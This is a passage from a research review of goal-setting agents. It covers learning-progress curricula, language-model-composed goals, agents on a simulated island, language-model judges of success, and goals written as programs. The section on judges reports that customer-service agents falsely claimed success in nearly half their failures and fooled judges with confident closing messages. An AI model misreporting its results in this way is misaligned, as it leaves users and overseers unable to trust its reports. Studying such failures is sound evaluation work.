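The estimates should agree for goals that the agent always achieves or always fails, and differ most for goals it is beginning to master, so the agent practises goals with a high δ more often. The two proposals are compatible, because disagreement about whether a scene satisfies a sentence suggests that the meaning is unclear, while disagreement about future reward suggests that the agent's ability is uncertain. But an agent that computes its own rewards might confuse the two, because a goal with an unclear meaning produces erratic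 rewards, which could also make the value functions disagree.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

The second suggestion is to practise the goals on which the agent is improving fastest. Learning progress on a goal g is the change in the agent's probability of success, P, over the next k episodes:

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

Since the agent can't observe future progress, most methods use recent progress as an estimate. Many use the absolute value of this progress, so that the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget. Mastered goals and impossible goals both show no progress.

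This method should therefore deal with "grow any lamp", which an agreement test would miss, but it might fail on nonsense. If the goal-achievement function happens to accept some scenes for "grasp blue red thing", the agent can get better at producing those scenes, and this will look like progress. The same can happen when the function accepts the wrong scenes for a meaningful sentence. The two filters would complement each other.

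*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested selecting goals by learning progress in a world with many impossible goals. The environment, Little-Zoo, is based on Playground but presents everything as text. It has six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores, and water. Plants need water to grow, herbivores need a grown plant, and carnivores need a grown herbivore.

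A goal in Little-Zoo consists of an instruction and a scene with four objects, and no missing objects are added later. The instruction combines one of two verbs with one of 25 things, and each place in the scene has 25 possibilities. This gives 2 × 25⁵, or about 19.5 million goals, of which 92% are impossible. The object named in the instruction may be absent, or it may be furniture that the agent is told to grow. The reason can also be less direct. For example, an agent can't grow a coyote in a scene with water, a baby coyote, a baby cow and a baby elephant, because it has no plant to feed the cow or the elephant.

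The experiments used smaller sets of goals with a somewhat lower share of impossible ones:

| Kind of goal | Share of goals | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | None will do |
| Grasp something | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |

In the main experiment, the agent had 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, or 20 episodes per goal on average. That is too few to measure progress on each goal separately, so MAGELLAN estimates it from similar goals. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters, which learns to act by reinforcement learning. A second, separately trained version of the same model reads a goal and predicts the probability C(g) that the agent will achieve it. It learns from the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes. MAGELLAN also keeps earlier copies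 of this predictor and compares their predictions:

ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

The agent then picks goals in proportion to this absolute learning progress. It also picks some goals completely at random, to find new ones it can learn. The share of random picks falls from 100% to 20%. Because the predictor is a language model, an outcome on one goal also changes its predictions for goals with similar descriptions.

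Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with random selection, a method that tracks each goal separately, and a method that uses groups of goals defined by experts. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goal. The expert-group method learned faster, mainly because the researchers had put all the impossible goals in a single group, so its random picks were seldom impossible goals.

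On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for goal groups defined by experts and 0.53 for tracking each goal separately, which assumes zero success on any new goal. MAGELLAN's errors were largest for growing carnivores, at 0.30.

Gaven and colleagues found that the trained predictor's representations grouped many impossible goals by what was missing, such as water. IMAGINE's word swaps can't make this distinction. But the grouping depended on training. With the language model's original representations, the agent learned only to grasp things and grow plants.

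Three features of the MAGELLAN experiment limit what it shows about imagined goals. First, MAGELLAN selects from a list of goals that the researchers prepared, so the experiment tests how agents choose goals rather than how they make them. Second, the environment signals whether the agent has succeeded, whereas IMAGINE has to judge for itself whether it has achieved an imagined goal. Third, Gaven and colleagues reduced the share of impossible goals to 80% because at 92%, random exploration found learnable goals too slowly for their computing budget. They also advise against generalizing their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

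### Goals with no record of success

An agent that selects goals by competence may stop practising a goal after a few failures and so never improve at it. *HERAKLES*, which uses MAGELLAN to choose goals in a simple survival game, addresses this problem in a second component that decides which skills the agent can use as steps towards a larger goal. This component usually offers only skills the agent is likely to carry out successfully, but it gives every skill a small minimum chance of selection.

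A deeper problem is that learning progress can't rank goals that the agent has never achieved, since all of them show zero progress. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, addressed this with 256 written goals in Craftax, a more complex survival game. Before training, they had a language model estimate which goals would help the agent learn which others, and which skills would indicate that it was ready for a new goal. The readiness of a goal m is:

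f(m) = E₀(m) + Σₛ E(s, m) P(s)

P(s) is the agent's current success rate on another goal s, and E(s, m) is the weight the language model gives to s as evidence of readiness for m. E₀(m) is the weight it gives to the possibility that the agent can learn m from scratch. The weights add up to 1, so f(m) rises towards 1 as the agent masters the relevant skills. For example, once the agent could collect 32 pieces of wood, this method began to give it more practice at collecting 64, although it had never succeeded at collecting that many.

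In one set of experiments, the agent had a single target goal and could practise the others to prepare for it:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at about the same level, but the agent learned faster with the estimates. Results varied considerably among the five runs. The comparison also puts the learning-progress method at a disadvantage, because that method counted progress only on the target and so chose among the other 255 goals at random. Most of the improvement came from the estimates of which goals help with others, while readiness mainly made some learning start earlier.

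When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing goals by learning progress alone did better than choosing them at random or by intermediate difficulty. Adding the language model's estimates sped up early learning slightly but made little difference by the end. The estimates helped more when the agent could perform an already learned skill as a single step, raising its final average success rate from 25.5% to 31.3%.

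IMAGINE could estimate an agent's readiness for an imagined goal without a language model, by checking whether the agent had mastered the known goals that were combined to make it. For "grow any plant", these might be "grow any animal" and "grasp any plant". But an agent that can grow animals and grasp lamps would look just as ready for "grow any lamp". A language model could distinguish the two goals before the agent tried either, because it has learned from human text that plants grow and lamps don't. Colas and colleagues excluded such models from IMAGINE because they wanted an agent that starts without knowledge of language or of what it can do with objects.

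## Language models that compose goals

A pretrained language model can screen out goals such as "grow any lamp", and it can also replace IMAGINE's word-swapping rule and write goals in words that the agent has never received. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to describe, compose and judge an agent's goals. The agent, LMA3, needs no social partner and doesn't train its own goal-achievement function. The language model was a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is weak by today's standards.

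### Three prompts in a kitchen

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings and picks a command, such as "take knife", from the 30 to 50 available. The kitchen is the same at the start of every episode, and the same actions always produce the same results.

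The agent calls the language model with three different prompts:

1. After an episode, the model receives the full record of actions and observations. It lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved and the step at which it achieved each one. This replaces the social partner.
2. Before an episode, the model receives the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. It writes a new goal and breaks it down into two to four goals from that list. This replaces the construction grammar heuristic.
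3. After the episode, the model decides whether the agent achieved the new goal and each of its subgoals. It also checks the list from the first prompt, which might include things that never happened. This replaces the goal-achievement function.

The second prompt comes into use only after 4,000 episodes. Until then the agent picks at random from the goals it has already achieved.

For each goal description, LMA3 stores the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved it, instead of using a policy network. To pursue a composed goal, it runs the stored sequences for the subgoals one after another, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then takes random actions. Replaying stored sequences works only because the kitchen never changes. Colas and colleagues chose this method to limit the cost of calling the language model, and they didn't study how well the skills generalize. LMA3 therefore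 provides evidence about making and judging goals, but little about what practice adds.

### Rearranging an apple and a potato

In one published example, the model composed the goal "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard". It broke this down into four subgoals:

1. pick up the yellow apple
2. take the yellow potato
3. place the yellow potato in the kitchen cabinet
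4. place the yellow apple in the cupboard

Word swaps could not have produced this goal from these four sentences, because it is longer than any of them and none contains the verb "rearrange". The model also treated "cupboard" and "kitchen cabinet" as the same piece of furniture, whereas IMAGINE's rule would treat them as unrelated labels.

The agent then looks up its stored sequence for each subgoal and runs all four. Each sequence was recorded from the start of an episode, so the third may include steps for picking up a potato that the agent is already holding. Finally, the model receives the record and decides whether the agent achieved the goal.

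It isn't clear whether completing the four subgoals counts as rearranging things inside a cupboard. To many English speakers, that means changing the positions of things already inside, but the subgoals only put them there. If the judging prompt accepts this, the goal has a looser success condition than its words suggest. Asking the model that wrote the plan to check the result may not catch the problem, because it could apply the same loose reading.

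### Many descriptions, few kinds of composed goal

LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinctly worded descriptions in 10,000 episodes, so "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" would count as two. Some descriptions used ideas that aren't in the kitchen's text, such as "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer".

Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 ordinary goals, such as slicing a yellow potato, that they didn't give the agent. After training, they used a hand-coded checker to search its stored sequences and found ones that achieved 98% of these goals on average. The agent's measured success rate was lower before the search because the first prompt sometimes described other parts of an episode instead of these achievements.

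The composed goals were much less varied. Most told the agent to prepare some kind of meal, with different ingredients or with a property such as "vegetarian" or "colorful". Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen setting. But descriptions from the same kitchen were far more varied, so the model's association of kitchens with cooking may also have contributed. Adding the second prompt made the goals only slightly more varied.

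Changing the first prompt had a larger effect. It originally contained 11 simple example descriptions, such as "roast a white onion". Colas and colleagues replaced them all with more abstract ones, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". The agent then discovered a wider range of goals, and more of them combined several actions. The use of category words such as "ingredient" also rose slightly. These examples are human input and clearly influenced which goals the agent found, although the paper describes LMA3 as needing no human or engineer input.

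The researchers, two of whom had also worked on IMAGINE, criticize it in the paper. They say IMAGINE could combine "cut the apple", "pick the apple" and "cut the parsley" to make "pick up the parsley". But they argue that in this kitchen its new combinations would either be meaningless, like "open the parsley", or already be among the 69 goals, which would make IMAGINE strictly weaker than an agent given all 69 from the start. They didn't run IMAGINE in CookingWorld, and their argument depends on a list that already covers the sensible combinations of verb and object. In Playground, the experimenters had withheld many of those combinations, and word swaps recovered most of them. Still, "open the parsley" is a fair example of the weakness that produced "grow any lamp".

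### How often a positive verdict is right

Colas and colleagues checked the judging prompt against human labels for 100 episodes, 56 successes and 44 failures. The model mislabeled 9% of the successes as failures (about five episodes) and 9% of the failures as successes (about four).

As with IMAGINE's rewards, the reliability of a positive verdict also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If it achieves a goal in a share p of episodes, the share of correct positive verdicts is:

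0.91p / (0.91p + 0.09(1 − p))

| Episodes in which the agent achieves the goal | Correct positive verdicts per 1,000 episodes | False positive verdicts per 1,000 episodes | Share of positive verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 86 | 35% |
| 20% | 182 | 72 | 72% |
| 56% (as in the sample) | 510 | 40 | 93% |

If the agent rarely achieves a goal, a judge that looks reliable on the sample would be wrong about most of the successes it reports for that goal.

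The calculation assumes that the error rates carry over to rare goals, which nobody tested. The rates could be lower if most failures are obvious, for example because the agent never touched the potato, or higher if the goals are long or vague. The sample is also small, with four errors in 44 failures, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. For a goal achieved in 5% of episodes, about 54% of positive verdicts would be correct at the low end of that range and about 19% at the high end.

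LMA3 is partly protected because it stores action sequences only for goals that the first prompt has listed as achieved. Most of these are probably real achievements, so the third prompt checks them under conditions closer to the bottom row of the table. The conditions for checking a newly composed goal are more likely to resemble the top row. Storing the shortest sequence is also risky because a short sequence that the model wrongly accepts can replace a longer one that works.

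### Agents that form goals as they go

More recent agents don't need a separate procedure for composing goals, because a language model can state a goal in its ordinary output. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* runs on Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. It writes itself a task, tries to solve it by running code, and can save notes to a file for later runs. On its own, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that check for perfect numbers and square numbers. The researchers note that such tasks are common in the model's training data. The agent often repeated a task if it hadn't recorded finishing it. Its choices were most varied when it recorded each task together with its actions and the outcome. The researchers judged the agent by reading what it did, so there is no success rate to compare with LMA3's.

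Larger models can also be repetitive. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and 175 people chose which of six potions to learn to brew. People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly brewed potions they could already make, so they scored higher than people during learning but much lower on a surprise test of every potion. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human choices, although it also spread its choices less evenly than people did. The experiment doesn't test how models compose goals, because they chose from a fixed menu, but it gives a reason to doubt LMA3's premise that a language model can stand in for human interests.

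In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed a much stronger model in a richer world. They ran 13 agents for 30 hours each. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.7, running as a coding assistant and connected to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no assigned task, though their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. The first message was only "Begin", and a program told the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but the agent kept its own memory files.

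One agent wrote that it wanted to try basketball, laid the ring flat on a ridge as a hoop, and threw cubes at it from below. It later arranged ten blocks as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Another agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it reviewed a list of earlier figures and chose one that the list lacked, such as a sailboat to go with an anchor. These goals combine familiar ideas with what is on the island. A rule that swaps words in known sentences could turn a ring into a basketball hoop only if its vocabulary already included "hoop".

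The agents themselves judged whether they had achieved such goals from the island's text reports of where everything was. Cloos and colleagues used a language model to label the activities in the transcripts, but the labels mainly show what an agent was doing, and they didn't systematically score success on self-set goals. They could check some claims against position data. For example, eight agents recorded climbing the island's highest point, and all eight had been there.

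One agent revised its own success condition. It had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then noticed that the cycles were too fast for the cube to have left its hands, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. This correction depended on the agent deciding to check. IMAGINE can't make such a correction for an imagined goal, because its only standard is its classifier's output.

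### A false belief in memory

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the 13 experienced agents had learned anything by comparing them with 13 new ones that ran on the same model but had empty memory files. Each agent had one hour for each of four tasks with numerical scores.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
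| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

On the last task, two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any new agent's. Cloos and colleagues suspected that false beliefs in the memory files caused the low towers. One weak tower builder's notes contained the belief that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that the agent should throw them into position instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and ran the edited and unedited agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

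Erasing a correct technique had the opposite effect. The island starts with enough blocks for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more. When Cloos and colleagues removed this technique from another agent's notes, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. The memory files therefore affected what the agents could do, although these tests covered only three selected agents.

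A written belief is easier to correct than an error spread across the weights of IMAGINE's networks, as long as someone knows the belief is false. Cloos and colleagues could tell which beliefs were false because they had built the island. An agent has to find out by testing its notes again. At least one agent did this after recording that the rock couldn't be placed. It tried again higher up and succeeded.

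### Language models as judges of success

Some agents now learn from attempts scored by a language model, so the accuracy of the scoring matters more than it did for LMA3's lookup table. In *SIMA 2* (2025), for example, Google's Gemini model sets tasks for an agent in three-dimensional virtual worlds and scores its attempts. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

An agent's own report is weak evidence of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 episodes in which language-model agents handled customer-service requests and a database recorded what happened. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in nearly half of its failures. Advani then tested whether five language models, acting as judges, could distinguish these false claims from real successes. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.65, meaning it ranked a random success above a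 random false claim 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, false claims made up only 3% of failures. The judges' test was hard because it excluded failures that the agent admitted, and the judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025.

Judges do better when they can inspect the outcome. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts by agents at phone tasks. The best judge, which received screenshots from the whole attempt, agreed with the final human label 90.9% of the time. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion, so there was little room for improvement. When Wang and colleagues rewarded agents using several judges, the more accurate judges produced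 better agents.

Judges vary in whether they more often accept failures or reject successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested general language models as judges of 292 attempts at web tasks. The models were right 77–89% of the time when they judged an attempt successful, but they recognised only 35–65% of the real successes. Such a judge would often leave a successful agent unrewarded. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), the source of those attempts, found that hand-coded, rule-based checks also rejected many attempts that experts accepted.

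Models that judge whether a robot has succeeded at a task tend to be too lenient. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% balanced accuracy. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully inserted. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to label the attempt a success, and longer reasoning didn't help. Cropping the video to the part that showed whether the attempt had succeeded raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points.

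*RoboJev* includes results for newer models, which received four images of each attempt, while RoboJev itself received at least ten:

| Attempts judged (balanced accuracy) | RoboJev | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 with one type of robot arm | 95.2% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| 80 of these, on two tasks left out of RoboJev's robot training | 92.5% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| 459 from other laboratories and robots | 78.2% | 77.8% | 73.9% |

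Accuracy fell only a little on a new task when the robot and setting stayed the same. It was much lower in other laboratories, although those attempts may also have been harder to judge. "Left out" refers only to RoboJev's own robot training, because nobody outside the companies knows what the general models were trained on.

We can repeat LMA3's calculation with these figures if we assume that GPT-6 Astra makes both kinds of error equally often. For a goal achieved in 5% of episodes, about 42% of the model's positive verdicts would be correct with the first robot arm, but only about 16% in the other laboratories. Both percentages would be lower if the model tended to report success. So using a much stronger model than LMA3's doesn't remove the problem with rare goals, at least when the model has to judge from a few images.

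*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language models can give contradictory rewards to the same attempt when the instruction is paraphrased. IMAGINE's short templates leave little room for paraphrase, but a language model may call the same piece of furniture a cupboard in one goal and a kitchen cabinet in the next. If the reward changes with the word, two goals that a person would consider identical have different success conditions.

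## Goals written as programs, and how people rate new ones

A goal can also carry its own success test, so that the agent has nothing to learn or guess about what counts as success. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, write each goal as a program that runs on a record of behaviour and returns a score. A simplified version of one of their ball-throwing goals looks like this:

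```
For any ball B and any bin H:
    first     the player is holding B
    then      B is moving and the player is not holding it
    finally   B has stopped moving and is in H
Score: 1 point for each success
```

An interpreter goes through the recorded states in order, tracks which line the player has reached, and adds a point when the last line becomes true. Replacing "is in H" with "is on the bed" makes a new goal, as does adding "and is standing on the rug" to the first line.

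Swapping part of a goal program changes the success condition directly, whereas when IMAGINE swaps a word, its learned classifier has to infer the new condition. The program also specifies an order of events. IMAGINE's classifier can't check that order because it compares a scene only with the start of the episode, so it couldn't tell a ball thrown into the bin from one carried there.

The program is exact, but it represents a throw only as a ball moving while nobody holds it, so a ball that the player drops or rolls into the bin also scores.

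### What people invent

Davidson and colleagues placed people in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture. They asked each person to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, using only what was in the room. The researchers translated 98 games into programs by hand. They left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex, so the collection is skewed towards goals that are easy to write as programs.

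To measure how much the games had in common, they counted conditions such as "at some point, the player holds X", ignoring which object X was. They found 126 different structures:

| Structures | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|
| The 5 most common | 47.5% |
| 58 others that occur more than once | 40.5% |
| 63 that occur exactly once | 12% |

The most common structure, which occurs 62 times, is the middle line of the program above. People therefore built much of their games from a few shared parts, but many also added something that nobody else used.

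They also chose objects sensibly. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody threw the laptop or a chair. One person who wanted to throw a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, because it wouldn't fit inside. A few people threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls. IMAGINE's word swaps would probably have produced "stack balls", since people threw balls and both threw and stacked blocks.

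In the preprint of the same paper, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) checked their translations against recordings of people trying out their own games. Of the 98 people, 86 met at least one component of their translated game and 56 met every component. This is only rough evidence that the translations were accurate, because some people may have failed at a correctly translated game, and a program can register a success while missing part of what the game's inventor meant.

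In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals for a simple game in which the player launches a ball. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box broken on the way. A language model drafted a program for each goal, and the researchers checked and corrected the drafts. They calculated what every possible shot would score under each goal and used the scores to guess which of two to eight goals a participant was demonstrating. The guesses were correct well above chance, so the programs captured at least some of what people were aiming for.

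### Recombining programs

To invent new games, Davidson and colleagues built a generator with two parts, a score for human likeness and a search for programs that score well. The score is a weighted sum of 89 features of a program g:

f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

The features φ measure things like the program's length, whether it uses every object it mentions, and whether its conditions ever came true in the recordings of people playing. To set the weights θ, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting a random part and growing a random replacement. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss:

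L = −log( exp f(g⁺) / (exp f(g⁺) + Σₖ exp f(gₖ⁻)) )

Here g⁺ is a human game and each gₖ⁻ is a damaged one. The loss is small when the human game scores well above the damaged ones.

The search keeps an archive with room for 2,000 games, each of a different kind. The kind depends on how many gameplay elements a game has, what they involve (such as throwing balls or stacking blocks), and whether the player must set up the room first. The archive starts with random programs instead of human games, and the search then repeats four steps:

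1. Pick a game from the archive at random.
2. Change it, for example by regrowing one part, deleting a part, or exchanging parts with another game.
3. Work out the new game's kind and its score for human likeness.
4. Keep it if the archive has no game of that kind yet, or only a lower-scoring one.

Scores fell sharply when the researchers removed the exchange of parts between two games, the closest equivalent to IMAGINE's word swaps. The generator also consulted recordings of play. In 76% of the generated games, every component had come true at least once in those recordings, compared with 29% when the generator couldn't consult them. This comparison favours the full generator, which had used the same recordings to choose its games. Still, the recordings gave it information about what is possible that IMAGINE's rule lacks.

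### How people rated the games

Half of the generated games scored higher for human likeness than the median human game. That alone proves little, because the search was designed to maximise this score. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked 100 new people to rate games without telling them where the games came from. Each person rated three human games, three generated games of the same kinds ("matched"), and three generated games of kinds that no participant had invented ("unmatched"). After some exclusions, this gave 892 evaluations, each with seven ratings from 1 to 5:

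| Average rating | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning to use the room | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant. Unmatched games were rated significantly less understandable, less fun to play, less fun to watch and less human-like than both. The recorded actions that counted towards a matched game usually differed from those that counted towards its human counterpart, so the matched games weren't simply copies.

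The human games covered only 47 of the 2,000 kinds, so the good result for matched games applies to about 2% of the archive. The other 98% are like the games in the last column, and may be slightly worse, because the analysis left out the ten unmatched games with the lowest human-likeness scores.

The ratings are also noisy. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study could have missed modest differences between human and matched games. Even the human games fell below "moderately human-like" on average. One reason may be that raters read descriptions GPT-4 had written from the programs, not the inventors' own words. Because raters judged only these descriptions, the study doesn't test whether the programs award points as a person would.

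### Sensible parts, odd wholes

Davidson and colleagues observe that the parts of an unmatched game can each make sense without forming a coherent whole. In one example, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks cubes on other blocks. The researchers point out that throwing and stacking have no obvious connection. The scoring counts the correct stacks and then subtracts four points for every golf ball in the bin, so the player loses points for making the throws the game describes.

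The golf-ball game has an exact success condition, unlike IMAGINE's "grasp blue red thing", and an agent could learn to score well by ignoring the golf balls. But there is no reason for anyone to want that combination. Earlier versions of the generator had this problem more often, and the researchers reduced it by adding features that check whether the parts of a game refer to the same objects. The human-likeness score is a sum, though, so high scores on other features can still offset poor coherence.

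### Exact meanings for "and", "or" and "not"

Davidson's programs give exact meanings to combined conditions, but the agent still has to learn how to achieve each new goal. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under certain assumptions an agent can combine both the meanings and the skills. In their setting, an episode finishes when the agent reaches an end state, such as having collected a particular object. Each task gives every end state either a high or a low reward. If these are 1 and 0, the rules for combining tasks A and B are:

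- A or B: max(r_A, r_B)
- A and B: min(r_A, r_B)
- not A: 1 − r_A

For an agent that collects coloured shapes, this gives:

| Object collected | Blue | Square | Blue or square | Blue and square | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beige square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Purple circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Combining skills is harder. If the nearest blue object is a circle and the nearest square is beige, an agent that has learned only the quickest ways to get something blue and to get a square may not know how to reach a blue square. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train the agent to estimate Q(s, g, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s while heading for end state g. A large penalty for finishing anywhere other than g forces it to learn a route to every end state. They prove that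 applying the same kinds of rule to these estimates gives the best possible behaviour for the combined task, with no further training.

In a simple video game, an agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything that was only one of the two. Two base tasks can divide the end states into four groups, and a combined task can include or exclude each group, so two base tasks are enough for 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

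"Not" is correct by construction here, so the agent, unlike Hill's agent, doesn't have to learn it from examples. But the rules carry over any mistake in the base tasks. If the reward for "blue" wrongly accepts a purple circle, "not blue" will wrongly reject it.

The proof assumes that all tasks share the same world and actions, that they differ only in the rewards for end states, and that each action always has the same result. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that breaking these assumptions made little difference in their experiments. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) examined the last assumption more closely. They show that when each action always has the same result, the agent needs only two sets of estimates, one for how good each action is when a given end state is wanted and one for when it is unwanted.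 The agent can then assemble any combined task by looking up the right estimates for each end state.

This stops working when actions can go wrong. Suppose an agent heading for room A sometimes slips into room B. If either room will do, the slip is harmless, but if only A will do, a longer and safer route may be better. The best action therefore depends on the whole set of acceptable outcomes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some worlds with n end states, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets requires a different action. In their experiments, combined skills stayed close to the best possible when slips were rare and fell further behind as slips became common. Even then, the goal keeps its exact meaning, because "blue and square" still covers only blue squares, though the agent may not take the best route to one.

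The algebra's "and" applies to whole outcomes, which doesn't always match what a sentence means. In Playground, "something has grown" and "there is a plant" would both be true of a scene where a lion has grown beside a rose. Davidson's programs apply both conditions to the same object by giving it a name, such as B for the ball.

### Defining the parts and translating the words

These guarantees hold only after someone has defined the basic conditions. Davidson and colleagues wrote code to test conditions such as "in", "on" and "holding", but left out a few rare ones that were too complex. The code could test these conditions because the simulator records where everything is. A robot with a camera would need a learned classifier to tell whether a ball is in a bin.

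*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns the meaning of each basic symbol from a small set of recorded behaviour, then combines the symbols by formal rules. In its experiments, this worked better on new tasks than learning to interpret whole expressions directly. The rules for combining symbols are exact, but errors in the learned symbols can still add up. If a goal joins three conditions, and the classifier for each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

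Language models now do much of the work of turning words into programs. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used them to write reward programs that divide a task into stages. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), a language model translates goals such as "Pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion" into programs. Each program reports success or failure and gives partial credit between 0 and 1, so an agent can learn from near misses.

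A program can run without errors and still have the wrong meaning. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid code and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating only goals, which video game testers had written informally. Every model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from things the formal language couldn't express. These scores can't be compared with those in *Planetarium* to measure progress, because *Planetarium* required models to translate whole problems.

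A person can read a program and correct a mistake before the agent starts to practise, which is an advantage over a learned classifier. This works only if the person can say what the correct program would be. Davidson and colleagues note that "I want to do well in school" has no obvious translation into a program, and that two listeners may understand the same goal differently. They suggest that such a goal might correspond to a range of programs with different probabilities.

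## Whether a new goal means what a person would mean by it

A success condition can be exact and still differ from the one a person had in mind. Evaluating a recombined goal means checking whether the agent's success condition matches the one defined by the designers' grammar and simulator, whether it matches what a competent speaker would mean, and whether anyone would want the agent to pursue the goal.

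The answers can differ even in Playground. The designers' grammar includes "grow any lion", although English speakers talk about growing tomatoes but raising animals, and wouldn't expect a lion to get bigger as soon as someone gives it water. An agent could also interpret "grow any lamp" as a speaker would, but there would still be no reason to want it to keep trying, because lamps can't grow.

The experiments described so far address different parts of this:

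| Experiment | Who or what judged the result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE on held-out goals | The simulator's rules | Agreement with the designers |
| AGILE arranging blocks into shapes | The researchers, by eye | Agreement with a speaker, on instructions from training |
| LMA3's judging prompt | People who labelled 100 episodes | Agreement with a speaker, for one language model's verdicts |
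| Ratings of generated games | People who read descriptions of them | Whether people find a goal sensible or fun |

IMAGINE's success rate of 0.76 on held-out goals measures only agreement with a script, since nobody asked people what they would count as growing a plant.

### Three readings of "grow"

Suppose an agent has learned "grow" only from animals. In every example, an animal got bigger after the agent brought it food or water. At least three readings of the word fit these examples equally well, and they give different verdicts elsewhere:

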